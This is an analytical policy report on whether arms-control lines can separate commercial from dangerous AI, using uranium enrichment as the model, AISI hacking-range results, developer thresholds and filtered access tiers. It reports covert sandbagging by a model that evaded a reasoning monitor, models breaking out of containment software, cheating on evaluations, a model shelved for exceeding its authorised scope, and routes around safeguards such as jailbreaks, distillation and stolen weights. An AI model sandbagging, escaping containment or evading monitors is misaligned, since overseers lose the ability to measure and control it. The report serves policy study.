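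The 1968 non-proliferation treaty does not list every dangerous activity, and its chief American negotiator, William Foster, told the Senate that a comprehensive definition was "not possible". The treaty forbids most states to make nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium under inspection. After Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in the early 1990s, the IAEA sought wider access for its inspectors, and states began to grant it through an Additional Protocol in 1997.

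### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose only in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. That access could expose far more than the system under inspection, because armed forces and companies will use AI in so many other products. They expect this problem to remain even after states understand better what AI can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence, uses their theory to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

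They advise limiting what states do with AI, not its development or possession. Other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the software behind it, though they can respond only after the damage is done. The limit on autonomous military action that Bessent described is of this kind, but it would be harder to check than most because an outsider can see a missile strike but not whether a person or a program ordered it.

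The study's 24 technologies do not include AI, so the forecast goes beyond its evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, means of production and technologies that merely improve other weapons. They argue that states have had little reason to limit these, so counting the absence of agreements would have overstated the support for their theory. Their rules excluded semiconductors and high-performance computers, although a quick rating put both in the dead zone. Within information technology, the study covered only software for breaking into or disrupting computers. These cyber weapons are the closest case to AI, and states have discussed limits on them without reaching an agreement.

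The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, makes a related objection to AI arms control. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a "category error", because states compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. That is a reason not to ban "AI", but some of those inputs are physical objects that an inspector could count.

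The forecast also treats AI as one thing, but AI can be divided, much as the study divided rockets and drones into periods with different ratings. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that computing hardware is easier to trace than models, data and algorithms. The article appeared in 2023, before the largest training runs took place at industrial sites that are hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the theory to these sites and places them "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. A system's weights could get another rating, and the narrow military tools built on them yet another.

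In a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the two political scientists still put AI in the dead zone, but they no longer treat its low distinguishability as fixed. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Firms might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

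Missiles became easier to recognise within about a decade, so military AI might too. But silos protected the missiles of the states that built them, whereas a state that marks its military AI mainly helps its rivals. A state that intended to cheat would leave the mark off, so inspectors would again have to examine unmarked systems.

### Four tests for an AI line

The theory and the uranium case together suggest four tests for any proposed line between commercial and dangerous AI:

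1. Gap: is there a range between what ordinary commercial products need and what is dangerous, with few products inside it, and will it stay that way for as long as the rule is meant to last?
2. Measurability: can an outsider who distrusts the owner find out which side of the line something is on, before anyone uses it to do harm, by a method that other experts can repeat and without learning more secrets than the owner will accept?
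3. Conversion cost: how much time, money, equipment and skill does it take to turn something on the permitted side into something on the forbidden side, and would others have time to notice and respond?
4. Commercial separability: can a state or company give up the dangerous side and keep nearly all the commercial value of the technology?

The criteria of measurability and conversion cost come mainly from Vaynman and Volpe. They treat the value of civilian uses mostly as background, so the other two criteria, the gap and commercial separability, come more from the example of uranium.

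There can be a gap between civilian and military technology without a sudden jump in difficulty. Uranium enrichment has no such jump, but its 20% limit could be several percentage points higher or lower and still separate ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material. Commercial products can fill a gap, as the spread of reactor fuel enriched to just under 20% shows. A line for AI has to allow for this too, because a threshold above every product on sale today is of little use if ordinary improvement takes next year's products past it.

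Measurability concerns both how well inspectors can detect cheating and how much secret information inspection reveals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a hard case of detection under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside but had different warheads, and the treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. A benchmark score would meet this standard only if rivals could reproduce it and the owner could not easily make a model score below its true ability.

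The difficulty of converting a civilian technology to military use is measured from the permitted item. For uranium, that item is reactor fuel, which still needs nearly a third of the enrichment work to become weapons-grade. Inspectors who visit often enough can catch this conversion in time even though it is fairly quick, but they could not catch one that took an afternoon. The difficulty also depends on who is converting the item, since a thief without centrifuges cannot enrich stolen fuel at all.

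A line can separate dangerous technology from commercial technology even without a natural gap between them, if civilian products on the dangerous side can be changed. Some civilian research reactors ran on weapons-grade uranium, but engineers could convert many of them to permitted fuel. There was no such alternative for anti-satellite weapons, because a ban on every spacecraft able to approach and interfere with another would also have ended docking and repair in orbit.

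Few real lines would fully pass all four tests, but strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Measurability is the hardest to do without, because a state that cannot tell which side of a line its rival is on gains little from a wide gap or a slow conversion. Whether a line passes also depends on what it is meant to divide. An AI model could pass a test as a system with filters and access rules but fail it as a file of weights.

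## Does dangerous capability arrive in a step or along a slope?

Uranium passes the gap test partly because it is physically impossible to make a working bomb below about 6% enrichment. AI would have a similar threshold if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly once models reached a certain size or level of skill, and regulators could then set a limit just below it. If abilities grow gradually instead, any limit has to fall between two similar products.

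### The trend in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 when it came out in March 2023. The best score had reached 142.3 by December 2024, 150 by August 2025 and 167 by September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen without an obvious jump, though Epoch found that it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year, and it has stayed close to that pace since.

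Individual abilities can improve unevenly even when progress on such a scale is a straight line. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a scale for hacking skill on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It comes from two government bodies that test models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a model solves a task 9% of the time (odds of one to ten), a model 400 points higher solves it half the time, and one 800 points higher solves it 91% of the time. Steady progress on the scale therefore takes success on any single task from rare to routine, which can look sudden to someone who watches only that task.

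METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates were about 4 minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%. For Anthropic's next big advance, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only a minimum of 16 hours, because its tasks are too short to measure reliably beyond that. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

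AISI's figures for hacking tasks show a slope that keeps getting steeper. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The evidence at the top of the range is thin because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could not measure its limit.

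The slope also depends on how much testers spend. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and testers limit costs by capping the number a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, and made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, which the averages don't show. These results don't amount to a jump, but a low token cap can make a model look further from a dangerous ability than it is.

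### The debate about emergence

In 2022 the evidence seemed to favour a step. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extending the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

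Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests gave credit only for a perfect answer. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, which is 3% when p is 0.5 and 59% when p is 0.9. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. In the large collection of tests they examined, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

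Their argument explained many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models stayed near chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The tasks covered general knowledge and school mathematics, so the result is only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities.

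Partial credit shows that a model was improving all along, but it can be a poor measure of harm. A bank gains nothing from a transfer with one wrong digit in the account number, and an intruder who gets most of the way through a network may leave with nothing.

### How a slope can produce a step

Suppose an attack requires completing 32 steps, and an AI system succeeds at each one independently with probability p. It completes the whole attack with probability p³², which is about 3% when p is 0.90, 19% when p is 0.95 and 72% when p is 0.99. A tester who measured only single steps would see an improvement from 90% to 99%, even though the system had gone from almost always failing at the whole attack to usually completing it.

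The change is less abrupt when measured by error rate. The system completes a tenth of its attacks when it fails at 6.9% of steps, and nine-tenths when it fails at 0.3%, so the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 21. A longer chain of steps requires lower error rates at both points but hardly changes this ratio. If the error rate halved every four months, getting from one point to the other would take about a year and a half. Critical mass has no comparable intermediate range, because a chain reaction in a given lump of uranium either sustains itself or dies out.

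Assuming that the steps are independent hides the effect of retries. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete all 32 less than once in a thousand attempts. With up to three tries per step, it would succeed at each step 99.2% of the time and complete the whole chain 77% of the time. Retries help only if a system notices its failures and recovers from them. AISI reports that until late 2025 extra tokens rarely improved results, because many models lost track of where they were and soon got stuck. Recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An attacker can also repeat the entire attack, and a system that completes it 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

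Failures can also be correlated. If half of all attempts go perfectly and the other half have a 90% chance of success at each step, the average success rate per step is still 95%, but 52% of attempts succeed instead of 19%. However, a system that lacks one necessary skill will fail at the same step every time, however good it is at the other 31, and retrying won't help. Learning that skill could then take it from no completed attacks to many at once, which is closer to a sudden jump.

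### The 32-step network

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers and servers. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

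A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never got past the ordinary office computers on the Cooling Tower network. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release.

By July 2026, four commercially available models had finished The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once in 10 attempts.

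These results can be compared with the independence formula, which assumes that every step has the same success rate p and that one failure ends the attempt. Under those assumptions, the average number of completed steps is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). Solving for p using each model's average gives a predicted rate of finishing all 32 steps, p³².

| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Predicted to finish | Finished |
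|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 21% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The formula gets the general shape right. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the implied error rate per step only halved, while the number of finished attempts went from none to three. But the results in every row of the table fall short of the prediction. Ten attempts are too few to draw conclusions from any one row, but the pattern across rows suggests that later steps are harder than earlier ones or that some attempts ran out of tokens. AISI's tests with different token limits support the token explanation. No model finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million limit.

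Tests of separate skills show a more gradual rise than the network test does. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. On easier tasks, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* puts Mythos Preview in the same top tier as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, neither of which had finished the network.

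The simulation favored attackers because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt used up only tokens. On a monitored network, each failed attempt could alert someone who would end the attack, and the success rate would be closer to the formula without retries. In its summary of a July 2026 study, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may partly reflect shortcuts.

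### A network built to last longer

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it had been the best model on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

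This is the closest thing to a step in the published results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. The models may have gained a skill they previously lacked, which would produce the kind of sharp step that correlated failures allow.

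Other measurements of the same models changed much less. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index was close to the existing trend. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI security testing company Irregular, found a sharp rise in overall hacking skill but almost no change in the ability to evade detection, at 52% against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Astra models solved the network every time, so their pass rates don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

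The test conditions also limit what the result proves. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's setup let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but it tested different targets from AISI, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI, however, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK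 cybersecurity test* (2026).

### When people have to carry out the steps

Hacking suits AI unusually well, because a model can carry out every step itself and check whether it worked. In biology, somebody has to work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

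The main measure was completion of the whole process, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others achieved, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

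Those percentages amount to about nine people completing the process across both groups. A trial that small can easily miss a real effect. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take about 300 people in each group, four times as many as each group had. The result is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect.

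The trial is weaker evidence still about the models of 2026. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra results show how much can change between two generations, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. The hacking trend is also not enough reason to assume the same rise in biology. If a novice has a one in ten chance of getting through the manual steps, perfect advice on everything else cannot raise the chance of success above one in ten. AI would have to improve the manual work itself, through better coaching or robots, before completion rates could rise much further. The trial also included only novices, and a trained biologist who is missing one piece of knowledge might gain more from the same model.

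### A threshold that the model does not contain

A model's effects can cross a threshold even when the model itself improves gradually. Small gains in reliability can take it from almost never completing a long task to usually completing it, and in hacking this has happened within months. Where the threshold falls depends on the model's weights, but also on the length of the task, the number of attempts, the money spent on tokens, the skill of the user and the strength of the defences.

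Critical mass also depends on circumstances such as the shape of the uranium and whether the surrounding material reflects escaping neutrons back. But physicists can calculate these effects in advance, and the enrichment floor holds for every design. AI testers cannot yet make such calculations. AISI had studied hacking models since 2023 and had built Zero Energy itself, but it still misjudged how long Zero Energy would last.

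A government could still define a threshold by what a model can do, for example by counting a model as dangerous if it solves Zero Energy in most attempts. It would have to specify the token budget, the defences and whether the safeguards were on, and retest updated versions, as Mythos Preview showed. Developers have the same difficulty with their own capability thresholds.

Under such a rule, the line would have fallen between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two general-purpose models that one company released in the same year. The line would also move over time, because as defenders repair the weaknesses that models find, solving an old simulation will be weaker evidence of danger to real networks. Uranium enriched to 90%, by contrast, will be as useful for a bomb in twenty years as it is now.

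## Are the models that developers call dangerous different from the ones they sell?

Leading developers set capability thresholds for their own models, and in 2026 some models crossed them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a model above a threshold has usually been the same model the company sells, with different limits on what each customer can do with it. This is evidence that dangerous AI is not a separate kind of system.

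### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, defines two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model helps an expert create a new threat, or does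 all the engineering without people.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making new weapons of this kind.

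These definitions mostly concern what people could achieve with a model's help, which is hard to measure directly. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory came close to measuring it, but took a summer. Developers therefore use substitute tests and then judge whether a model meets the definitions.

OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with pass marks based on human experts' scores. On one test, Astra scored 63% against a pass mark of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer in case the refusals concealed knowledge, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment and would have passed two without it. OpenAI thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative, and it treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. For the Critical level, OpenAI used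 four other tests, with provisional pass marks that drew on a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra failed all four.

Anthropic relies more on expert opinion. It asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with the help of a "helpful-only" version of its model, which has no safeguards, and to rate that help from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4. The company concluded that this one was below CB-2 because it lacked original ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. It found CB-1 harder to judge but applied the CB-1 protections anyway. Anthropic says that once the right protections are in place, it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed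 a threshold.

That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, because a developer that overrates its model's danger does little more than inconvenience its customers. Under a treaty that banned models above a danger threshold, that developer would lose the product, so it would have a reason to rate the model too low.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by AI. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold.

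Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data, so it built a second test from flaws that became known later. Astra's best result on that test was 31.5%. OpenAI's specialists also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser without some of its normal protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

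In Irregular's independent tests, Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks in the main set, which involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical is about hardened targets, so its declaration that Astra was Critical depended heavily on its own experiments. AISI's Zero Energy results supported the declaration in December, but in September a government that had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra just below Critical.

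### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's releases are the clearest evidence that one model can be both dangerous and commercial. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because hackers could use it to break into networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). About 150 organisations received access, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

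On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model at the same price, and a footnote explains that their names differ because of their safeguards. The accompanying system card confirms that they have the same weights.

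The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They flag requests that involve hacking, most biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

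Anthropic repeated the arrangement twice. It says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, are two configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, also share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Some versions fall between the two. Anthropic planned to offer some biologists Fable 5 with the biology filters removed and the hacking filters in place. Mythos also runs inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without passing the checks for direct access to Mythos. These businesses pay for work done by the restricted version, but the product limits what they can ask it to do.

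On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export control directive. The directive covered both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so in this case the US government did not treat Anthropic's filters as separating a dangerous model from a commercial one.

### Astra with and without the filters

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical, the company's most serious cybersecurity rating. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. By the end of the month OpenAI had also launched "dots", always-on assistants that use Astra to deal with email and other recurring work. The rating led to more safeguards and a staged release, but Astra was still a mass-market product within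 weeks.

The public version refuses most advanced hacking requests, but security professionals who pass OpenAI's checks can apply for Daybreak Blue, a more permissive level of access. OpenAI measured how often two of its models completed security tasks at each level.

| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
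| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulating an attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The difference between the two columns is very large, but it is almost as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. So it measures how strict the filters are and is weak evidence of how dangerous the model would be without them. Daybreak Blue access also has limits. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, some of which were outside the programme's purpose.

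OpenAI describes these as configurations of a single model, which is less explicit than Anthropic's statement about identical weights. Some of the limits are in the weights, because OpenAI trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI took a different approach earlier in the year. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* describes a model that the company fine-tuned to be more permissive and offered to verified security workers. That dangerous version had different weights, although it came from the same original training run as a commercial model.

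Google has adopted a similar policy. Futurum Group's analyst report *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* finds that all three companies now keep their most capable hacking configurations in separate access tiers.

### Models that stayed behind

Some evidence suggests a separation, because OpenAI for a time sold one GPT-6.1 model while withholding another. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI still upgraded the cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1 at its DevDay event.

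The reported reason was GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, which further training can change, rather than abilities no product should have. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it outperformed GPT-6 Astra at a lower cost. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public model, High in AI self-improvement.

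OpenAI's smaller models are better evidence that a line can be drawn between dangerous models and others. When the company added GPT-6 Sol and the even cheaper GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it rated both High in cybersecurity, below Critical. On the test built from recent flaws, Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of cases and Luna in none, compared with 31.5% for Astra, which was rated Critical. In another internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software of the kind used to contain AI systems, while Sol and Luna each broke through one. These gaps were clear enough that a regulator could have set a limit between Astra and the cheaper models.

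The separation lasted about two months. In November InfoCity reported that GPT-6.2 Sol had also reached Critical. OpenAI presents Sol as an everyday assistant and charges a quarter as much for it as for Astra. In a coding test, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Any rule that banned Astra but allowed Sol in September would have banned Sol too before the end of the year.

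Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is also close to Opus 5.5 in ability, at least at finding known software flaws. Anthropic recommends its Opus models as the starting point for most coding and office work, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). On a test of rediscovering 1,829 published flaws, Mythos found 89.6%, and Opus with its safeguards off found 81.3%, as Help Net Security reported. The test is Anthropic's own, and finding a known flaw is easier than building an attack, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

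Developers also keep some versions permanently private, including helpful-only models for safety testing. These come from the same training as the products but lack the safeguards. Other models stay private only until their safeguards are ready. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to release Mythos widely in February but spent four more months on protections. The public got a Mythos-class model in June, under the name Fable.

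### Filtered access and the four tests

If the weights are the same, the only place left to draw a line is between filtered and unfiltered access. That line does best on commercial separability. Anthropic sells Fable at the same price as Mythos, and the filters affect few sessions, so it can give up selling unfiltered access to the public and keep nearly all of its business. But biologists lose a great deal because the filters block most requests in their field, and defenders are affected because they need many of the abilities that attackers want. Both companies have responded by widening access for people they have checked. Neither has had to give up the unfiltered model, which it must build before it can sell the filtered one.

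The two kinds of access differ widely on the most sensitive tasks, as the Daybreak figures show, but the developer decides how much they differ and can change that at any time. In September Anthropic began allowing every Fable user to search source code for vulnerabilities. In November, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says that its protections are as strong as before, and the drop may only mean fewer harmless requests blocked by mistake, but an outsider would find that hard to confirm. Filters also misjudge some requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones.

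How hard it is to turn filtered access into unfiltered access depends on who is trying. It can be very hard for a member of the public. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets any request past the filters, and did not find one for Fable 5, though AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. OpenAI used the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours of a powerful chip's time for part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards. Its searches found some new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them. Another route is distillation, and Amodei worries that a model trained on Claude's answers could acquire its dangerous abilities without its limits. A thief who took the weights could avoid the company's filters and would face only the refusals trained into the model.

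The developer can convert the filtered version of a model to the unfiltered one by changing a setting. A government with legal power over the developer, or a contract with it, could ask for the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, so the government did not need to break any filter to benefit from the unfiltered version. Enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade takes long enough for frequent inspections to catch it, but changing a customer's access might take minutes and need no new equipment.

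A rival state could easily check that the public version refuses forbidden requests by opening an account and sending some. It could also read the system cards, which is how most governments know that Astra reached Critical. But neither check would show whether an intelligence agency was using the same model without filters. The evidence for that is in account lists, filter settings and usage logs on the company's computers or, if the agency runs its own copy, on the agency's. Inspectors who could read the company's logs would also see what thousands of businesses were working on, which is the problem that Vaynman and Volpe expect with highly integrated technologies.

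The outside testers Irregular, SecureBio and AISI have seen models with some safeguards off, but at the developer's invitation, and none of them works for a rival government. A foreign inspector with the same access would also have to worry that the model was underperforming on purpose. In an experiment described in its system card, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though it caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance, even though it built the model and could read its reasoning.

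## How much work turns a commercial model into a dangerous one?

The developer of a filtered model can lift the filters by changing a setting. Other people have less access, perhaps only a customer's account or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Breakout time measures how long a state would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb. A similar measure for AI would be the money, skill and time needed to turn a commercial model into a dangerous one.

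The amount of work depends largely on whether the commercial model already has the dangerous skill. Some models have it but refuse to use it, so users only need to remove the safeguards. Others lack it, so someone has to add it by fine-tuning. A model may also have more skill than it usually shows, and better tools, repeated attempts or longer reasoning can bring it out without changing the weights.

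The amount of work also depends on who is trying. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with money and computing power comparable to a developer's. The largest models take so much computing power to run and alter that the risk lies mainly with the richer groups. But a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, and an ordinary user can then download the result.

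### Taking the safeguards away

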